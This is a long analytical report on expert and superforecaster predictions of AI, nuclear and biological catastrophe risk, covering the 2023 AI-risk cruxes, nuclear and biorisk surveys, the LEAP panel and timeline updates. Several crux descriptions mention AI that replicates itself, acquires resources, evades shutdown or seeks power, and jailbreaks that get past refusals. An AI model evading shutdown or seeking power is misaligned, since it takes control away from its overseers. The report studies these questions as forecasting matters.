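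Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts had given lower estimates of every risk, but those who best predicted events showed no such pattern. This makes it more likely that the low estimates came partly from the scoring method.

The scores therefore can't show which camp to trust about 2100. The experts deserve some credit for their forecasts of the pace of AI, but the two groups disagreed more about what advanced AI would do.

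### The 2023 cruxes

A fairer test would use events that both camps had identified beforehand as important. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists 37 such cruxes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts, began with a median forecast of 25% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, began at 0.10%. Participants estimated how likely each crux was and what their forecast would be if it happened, and the researchers calculated what the forecast would be if the crux did not happen. All but one of the cruxes resolve by 2030.

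The table shows where eight of the forecasts stood in December 2026. Each pair of figures gives the concerned group's median first, then the skeptics'.

| Crux | Status | Chance given in 2023 | Catastrophe forecast if yes | Catastrophe forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Arguable | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Met | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.75% / 0.10% |
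| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Open | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.78% / 0.10% |
| Developers disable a costly AI after power-seeking behavior | Arguable | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.78% / 0.12% |
| Two major powers formally at war for a year | Not met | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.89% / 0.12% |
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | Not met | 30% / 25% | 22% / 0.20% | 10% / 0.10% |
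| Two AI-caused disasters, the second larger | Not met | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.38% / 0.10% |
| Enforced international pause of six months | Not met | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 21.75% / 0.10% |

The coding crux required an AI able to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030, with the detailed rules left to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some of the best evidence that AI has met this standard is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, so Alpöge almost certainly did not write it by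 hand. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compile without an error.

However, a proof is an unusually favorable case, because Lean rejects any invalid step, while an ordinary program can compile and still do the wrong thing. One enormous success also doesn't establish that an AI can do this reliably. The crux is probably closer to met than not, but a strict judge could say it hasn't been met.

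A verdict that the milestone had been reached would hardly change either camp's forecast, since both had thought that outcome more likely than not. The concerned median would stay at 25%, and the skeptics gave 0.12% whether or not the milestone was reached. Only a failure to reach it by 2030 would have changed a forecast much, lowering the concerned median to 16%.

**Novel mathematics.** This crux required an AI system to be "responsible for" solving an open problem from David Hilbert's list, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem (each carries a $1 million award), or the Collatz conjecture. An AI counted as responsible if a panel from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, judged that prompts to it had produced key pieces of the solution.

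AI has met that condition more than three years early. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists, followed in November. The Lean community checked the proof within a day and certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026).

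A panel could quibble about how much credit Claude deserves for Riemann. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which others are still checking. Neither complication affects Navier–Stokes.

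Oddly, the skeptics had thought a yes on this crux twice as likely as the concerned participants had. The skeptics said a yes would put their forecast at 0.12%, while the concerned participants said it would put theirs at 20%, lower than the 23.75% they gave if no AI solved such a problem. Participants spent only about ten minutes on this forecast and gave no detailed reasons. Perhaps some thought that an AI this good at mathematics could help with the theory of making AI safe.

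Both of the concerned group's conditional medians are also below its starting median of 25%. A single person whose forecasts were consistent could not give these figures, because the overall forecast has to lie between the two conditional ones. But each median can come from a different participant, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

Others reacted to the proof very differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks it is equally possible that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The 2023 forecasts fit neither reaction well, because the concerned participants had said that a famous proof would be, if anything, mildly reassuring.

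**Dangerous capabilities.** The third crux, on which the researchers expected the two camps to converge most, is still open. It resolves as yes if, by 31 December 2030, the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), or a project with similar aims, concludes that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation. The evaluators must find all three abilities, based on evidence from real conditions or tests that closely simulate them. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

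A yes on this crux would raise the skeptics' median forecast tenfold, to 1%. The skeptics put the chance of a yes at 1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. This was the only one of the three cruxes that could have made the typical skeptic noticeably more worried.

### The remaining cruxes

None of the other cruxes in the table has clearly been met. Several can't be resolved before 2030 because they depend on a survey, an opinion poll or a stock index reading that year. One of these is the skeptics' strongest crux, whether the median superforecaster will by then put the risk from AI at 5% or more.

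Other cruxes are hard to resolve because of their wording. It is unclear, for example, whether a developer that paused or withdrew a model without deleting it tried to "disable" it. Another crux required four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same useful means, such as resources and survival. One participant complained that the forecast was "essentially meaningless" without knowing who would judge what counted. A third depends on whether a panel would place a laboratory from a non-democracy among the world's top four. Almost no one's forecast depended on these last two cruxes.

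Participants may also not react as they said they would. After the concerned group spent ten minutes on the crux about escalating AI disasters, their median forecast of the risk if the answer was yes was 37%. After about an hour's thought it was 17%, so a yes had gone from raising their forecast to lowering it. Some concerned participants also lowered their forecasts during the project because governments had started to pay attention to AI, although the group had often said that new policies would barely affect their forecasts.

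The skeptics' indifference to AI's progress is harder to defend given their own arguments. One of their main arguments was that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, and their median estimate of the risk would halve if investment in AI collapsed. Faster progress ought therefore to worry them. They did say that their median would triple to 0.30% if the computing power needed for a leading result fell a hundredfold within a month. But they had decided that coding and mathematics were the wrong areas to watch, and AI has since advanced most visibly in those areas.

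### Speed and consequences in the military dispute

Defense analysts could make the same mistake about pace that the superforecasters made and still have good reasons for their view of how AI will affect the balance of power. An analyst who agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons would protect a state against an AI-enabled rival might give the necessary capability a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, adoption a 60% chance if it arrives, and a decisive effect only a 2% chance if it is adopted. The overall forecast is 0.36% (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.02). If the capability arrives next year, the analyst will have been badly wrong about speed, but the forecast will rise only to 1.2%.

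The early arrival of a capability can even create disagreement between forecasters who had agreed. The two imaginary forecasters in the first section both gave a 9% chance of a major shift, but one mainly doubted adoption and the other mainly doubted the capability. Once the capability exists, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 10% (0.2 × 0.5) and the second's rises to 30% (0.6 × 0.5).

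## Nuclear and biological risk: specialists and superforecasters compared

Those two forecasters would have found their disagreement sooner if someone had asked them to assume that the capability existed and then estimate what would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked questions like this of nuclear weapons experts and, in a separate study, of biologists and biosecurity researchers. Many of them work on deterrence, arms control or weapons threats, so they are closer to defense analysts than most of the 2022 tournament's experts were. They answered questionnaires individually and did not have to persuade each other.

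A conditional forecast, written P(U|C), is the probability of an outcome U if condition C is met. People who disagree about how likely C is can still agree about P(U|C). But, as with mask mandates in the COVID-19 study, P(U|C) can reflect both the effects of C and other circumstances that C is a sign of. An arms control treaty, for example, might lower the forecast partly because countries that can agree on one are already getting along better. The nuclear researchers therefore asked forecasters to count both when C was an event, such as an invasion, but only the causal effect when C was a policy.

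### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters between March and August 2024. Experts needed at least five years of work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. To broaden the sample, the researchers asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would not. They also interviewed thirteen senior policy experts to help choose events and policies on which the field might disagree.

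The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of 401 members of the public said 10%.

The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 1% to 18.5%. About a quarter of them gave forecasts no higher than the superforecasters' median. The researchers also asked both groups whether deterrence is fragile or robust, whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation, and whether total disarmament is desirable. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and experts who thought deterrence fragile did not give significantly higher forecasts than those who thought it robust. The samples were small, so the study could have missed a real link between these views and the forecasts.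 Still, the fivefold gap between the medians may be due as much to how people assign probabilities to rare events as to what they believe about nuclear strategy.

The superforecasters' 1% is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, by 2050. Ten million deaths is a much lower threshold, and the 2045 deadline is too close to 2050 to explain the lower probability. Different people answered, so no individual's forecasts were necessarily inconsistent, but medians for events this rare could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

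### Agreement about what events would mean

Participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030 and how each event would change their forecast of catastrophe. An inadvertent detonation here means that a country launches a weapon because it wrongly believes it is under attack, while an accidental one means that a weapon explodes without any order from leaders.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: experts / superforecasters | Risk of catastrophe multiplies by: experts / superforecasters |
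|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% / 0.5% | 4 / 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% / 0.1% | 3 / 3 |
| Accidental detonation | 1% / 0.05% | 1 / 1 |
| Russia–US fighting that kills over 500 in a year | 5% / 1.8% | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% / 19% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% / 30% | 1.5 / 1.2 |
| India–Pakistan fighting that kills over 500 in a year | 20% / 6.5% | 1.4 / 1 |

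The inadvertent detonation best shows why conditional questions are useful. The experts thought it thirteen times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet the median member of each group would triple their forecast if it happened. The groups also differed almost threefold on the chance of fighting between Russia and the United States, but they nearly agreed on how much it would change their forecasts.

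The two groups would still be far apart after an inadvertent detonation. If each group started from its median, the experts' estimate would rise from 5% to 15% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 3%. The experts' estimate would still be five times as high, and the gap would grow from 4 to 12 percentage points. Members of each group also disagreed widely. After a deliberate attack, the middle half of the experts would multiply their estimates by anywhere from 1.5 to 31.

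Conditional forecasts can show where someone thinks the danger lies. An imaginary expert who holds the group's median on each question sees a 5% risk overall, a 25% chance that China invades Taiwan, and 2.3 times the overall risk if it does. The risk after an invasion is then 11.5%, which contributes 0.25 × 11.5, or about 2.9 points, to the total of 5. More than half of this expert's estimated risk of nuclear war therefore comes from scenarios in which China invades Taiwan. If 2030 came without an invasion, their forecast should fall to about 2.8%. For an imaginary superforecaster with that group's medians, a 19% chance of invasion and 1.9 times the risk, Taiwan accounts for a little over a third (0.19 × 1.9 = 0.36). These shares are rough because only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers on the effect of an invasion.

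Many events left the median forecast unchanged, including summits between adversaries, a North Korean nuclear test, an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and ballistic missile submarines becoming more detectable. The submarine result is striking because Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive advantage depends partly on AI finding the quietest submarines. However, the survey covered only mass death, so its results would not show whether a country that could no longer hide its submarines might give way to threats without a war.

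### Agreement about policy

In the second questionnaire, participants estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how likely governments were to adopt it. The table gives medians, with experts first.

| Policy | Cut in risk | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% |
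| Failsafe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways that error or malfunction could cause a launch | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% |
| Joint framework for assessing AI in nuclear command, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% |
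| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% |
| All six together | 50% / 42% | not asked |

Experts and superforecasters agreed more about policy than about risk, most clearly about priorities. When the researchers asked which of six policies they would most like a nonprofit to promote with $500 million, the two groups' average rankings put the six in the same order, with the crisis network first, failsafe reviews second and the AI framework third. The groups were also fairly close on how far all six together would reduce the risk. On single policies, though, the experts expected reductions 1.7 to 3.3 times as large as the superforecasters did.

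Participants also had less room to disagree about percentage reductions in risk than about the risk itself. A reduction can't exceed 100%, and few participants thought any of these policies would do harm, whereas forecasts of a catastrophe can differ a hundredfold. The median expert estimated that the crisis network would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the median superforecaster.

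The gap widens again once the estimates include the effect of funding. The median expert thought $500 million would raise the network's chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, and the median superforecaster thought from 10% to 18%. Multiplying the extra chance by the benefit of adoption gives a risk reduction of 0.085 points for the expert (0.10 × 0.85) and 0.008 for the superforecaster (0.08 × 0.1). Both groups would give the same advice to a donor who had already decided to spend the money on nuclear risk, but their estimates would be about ten times apart for a donor choosing between nuclear risk and something else. This is only a rough calculation, and Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, partly because the survey did not separate a war that kills 10 million people from one that kills far more.

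The researchers also acknowledge that their list of policies leaned "dove"-ish. Some experts think that stronger arsenals make war less likely, but the list offered them little beyond a few options about low-yield weapons, and none of these were among the six general policies in the table. The experts therefore agreed on priorities within a list that hawks would not have written. The sample also matters for a defense audience, because most of the experts came from universities and think tanks, with few from government or the military and very few from Russia, China or the Koreas. Those with government ties tended to give lower forecasts of catastrophe, though the difference was not statistically significant. Experts with more years in the field expected less from the policies.

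Other critics doubt that anyone can put useful numbers on nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an exercise from March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated their chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. The highest answer was 0.02% and the lowest was four million times smaller. Past forecasts do little to settle the dispute. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but that is consistent with a 20% forecast.

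Even so, asking forecasters about policies is useful where governments are still deciding what to do about military AI. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters from Metaculus judged which confidence-building measures on AI and nuclear command might succeed.

### The risk of an epidemic if AI can help

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They also asked how the answer would change if large language models (LLMs) reached various levels of skill. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%.

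One of the thirteen capability scenarios used the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with the help of 57 expert virologists. If an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on it, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline. At the minimum death toll, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to an expected 1,200 deaths a year.

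Most participants thought that AI would not match the top team on the test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at written tests, and this time the experts and superforecasters made the same mistake.

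The experts' two figures were at least consistent with each other. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given the capability at 1.5% can give the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once the capability has arrived, the same person should adopt the 1.5% figure. The main attraction of the method is that the conditional forecast remained usable when the date turned out wrong, whereas a forecast that "AI will raise the risk slightly" would have become useless.

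The median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI, if companies also kept their models' weights private and blocked jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The safeguards work only if every leading developer adopts them, and a model whose weights are already public can't be recalled.

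The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the superforecasters' results on the capability scenarios as "similar" to the experts'. Much of this agreement could come from the choice of outcome rather than the use of conditional questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1% for experts and 0.01% for superforecasters, as *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports. The new study asked about a much smaller disaster only a few years away. The 2022 groups were already closer on disasters of that size, and the experts expected fewer bioweapon attacks killing 100,000 people than the superforecasters did.

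Both groups expected the virology result around 2030 or later, so they hardly disagreed about timelines. The study therefore can't show whether conditional questions help people who disagree about timelines to agree about consequences. The nuclear study is the better test, and its participants agreed about how much events would multiply the risk but not about how large the risk was.

### From a test score to a laboratory

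Before the 2025 study appeared, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence at the time did not support the popular concern about AI and biological danger, and that researchers lacked a sound theory of how AI would add to the risk. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between the usual tests and an estimate of real-world danger. Righetti faced the same difficulty in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which sets out a method for turning test results into expected deaths, and stressed the need for better evidence. The experts in the 2025 study may have been more worried than most biologists, because the researchers recruited some of them from workshops on AI and biosecurity.

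A randomized trial has since tested one part of this risk, whether LLMs help novices do basic laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks that included growing human cells and producing a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

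| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The LLMs made no statistically significant difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted this result least accurately, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could be partly chance.

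Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The 2022 experts similarly underestimated AI benchmark scores and overestimated carbon capture. AI does help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as people who had only the internet.

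The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so its result is weak evidence of what a novice could do now. The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find only a 7% success rate with LLMs, rising to 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may prove too low, just as the forecast date for virology was too late.

The same survey gives a rough check on the 2025 study's conditional forecasts. If experts had updated as those forecasts implied, estimates of the epidemic risk would have moved toward 1.5% after o3 matched the virologists in April 2025. Parry and colleagues began their work that August or later, and their 77 forecasters put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, even though their question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different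 people, and some may not have heard about the virology result or may have trusted the safeguards. Having more superforecasters probably doesn't explain the low estimate, because those in the 2025 study had answered much as the experts did. The milestone seems to have mattered less to forecasters after it happened than when it was hypothetical.

Forecasts agreed more closely when they were conditioned on events nearer to the physical danger. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which half of the novices with LLMs completed the core tasks, the median outbreak risk was 1.3%. In the 2025 study, experts put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza. The two estimates were nearly the same even though the panels were different and the tasks were not identical. Researchers can also measure the success rate in a trial again.

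The Forecasting Research Institute now also asks conditional questions of AI models, some of which forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four models gave a median 0.47% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. The institute then asked each model to assume that AI capabilities over the next six months would reach the top quarter of the model's own expected range. Their median estimate rose by a factor of only 1.42, to roughly 0.67%. This suggests that somewhat faster progress would do little to close the gap between people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten.

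The laboratory trial brought the forecasters closer together. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and thirty left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of their forecasts for future risk also became much narrower. In 2022, participants had seen one another's forecasts and argued over them for months with little effect, which suggests that the trial's results caused most of the change. But Parry and colleagues revealed the results and the predictions together, so their effects can't be separated with certainty.

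## Panels that re-ask the same forecasters, 2025 and 2026

Parry and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, so they could see who had changed their minds after the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this on a larger scale with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in the summer of 2025 and plans to run for three years.

### The panel

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The survey was also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Defense analysts are not one of the four expert groups, though some of the think-tank staff may study defense. The mix is still broader than in 2022, when most experts specialized in some catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy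 recommended $1,071,000 in funding over two years, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

Panelists in the 2022 tournament spent four months in teams trying to persuade each other. LEAP's members fill in surveys, each on one theme such as robotics or AI in science, and write down their reasons. The institute calls the surveys monthly, though the first nine took about a year. Many questions require a number for the end of 2026 or 2030, so the first forecasts can be checked soon.

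The institute did not repeat a question to the panel until the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, so most of the direct evidence on whether panelists have changed their minds comes from a single question.

### What experts, superforecasters and the public expect

That question used a ten-point scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the public's answers with those of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, about nine months apart. The table also includes forecasts from other questions. It shows medians except in the two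 rows on importance.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expected importance of AI, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean expected importance of AI, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 that an AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

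The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters moved. Their most common choice for AI's probable level changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public barely moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Over nine months of rapid progress, three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised theirs by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

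The two groups have also drawn closer on AGI. The institute asked when most panelists would agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047. In 2022 the medians were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters, so the experts' date has gone from 14 years earlier than the superforecasters' to three years later. The definitions and the people differ between the surveys, so the experts did not necessarily become more cautious. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, someone who held both expert medians would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8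 × 0.5).

Groups with similar medians can still contain a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts now disagree with one another about the pace of AI at least as much as they disagree with superforecasters. In the fourth survey, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that people with similar forecasts often had opposite reasons, for example that the boom in data centers is a bubble or that AI agents will soon pay for it.

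### How the panel's early forecasts have held up

The programming forecast failed almost immediately. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median expert's forecast for 2030. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together already solved three, so ability improved less than the score did.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of several groups, including Todd's own as a LEAP panelist, and also found that most had underestimated AI progress. Todd had been more bullish than most, but expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had already scored 94% by September 2026. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over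 the period, that is about 4% a year, and OpenAI released its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year after the survey.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The superforecasters' larger upward revision therefore looks like a correction of a larger error, which is consistent with the 2022 results.

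Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities the most and its use by less. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Defense analysts would predict roughly this pattern for armed forces, although civilian offices can adopt software more easily than a brigade can.

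### Three scenarios and no way to reject them

A dispute over one question from the first surveys affects how to read the later ones. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match at that time. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid.

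A critic objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and that the question had no "none of these" option. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose the slow scenario, and its label might have made it seem like the minimum. A coauthor of the paper, speaking personally, replied that the question asked only for the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower. The coauthor added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered the extremes. Some panelists had thought that the slow scenario had already arrived.

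The reply is reasonable for a question about the middle of the range, and events have weakened the complaint about the lowest option. In that slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard research problems, which stopped being true of mathematics in 2026. A more lasting problem is that each scenario combines many abilities. A world where AI is superhuman at mathematics but robots are clumsy fits none of the three well, yet military forecasters most need to ask about that world because many obstacles to using AI in war are physical. The scenarios also cover only what AI can do, not whether anyone uses it.

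The second objection was that the institute had reported the predicted shares as probabilities, so that 23% became a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI abilities and a 49% chance of hardly any progress. In the first case nearly everyone would choose "rapid", and in the second nearly nobody would. The average share she expects is about 51%, but the most likely share is close to 100%, and the question did not say which to report. The institute accepted the criticism, which a blogger called titotal set out in full, and reworded both the paper and the announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

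### Risk and security questions

The panel has answered a survey on security and geopolitics, and a later one on major risks that also touches on military matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as one of the most likely sources of an AI disaster, behind both errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

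That survey, from May and June 2026, asked experts for forecasts conditional on the same slow and rapid scenarios. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. This fivefold difference is close to the fourfold rise in superforecasters' estimates when they were asked, after the 2022 tournament, to assume AGI by 2070.

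The question closest to the balance of power concerned political systems. China and Russia are now the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

Another question showed how much can depend on a resolution rule. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used national security powers to order Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models closed to all foreign nationals. The order did not count because the models had already been released.

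### A large revision in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts about every quarter. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his middle date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed.

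Less than three months later, the group's forecasts had changed a great deal. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human team in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

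They name a report from the evaluation group METR as the biggest reason. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. It combined many test results into one index and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

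Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate, which is about what simple arithmetic gives (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They had put a probability on a measurable quantity, and they changed their forecast when the measurement came out far higher than expected. Adversarial collaborations try to arrange this sequence, which months of argument in 2022 did not produce.

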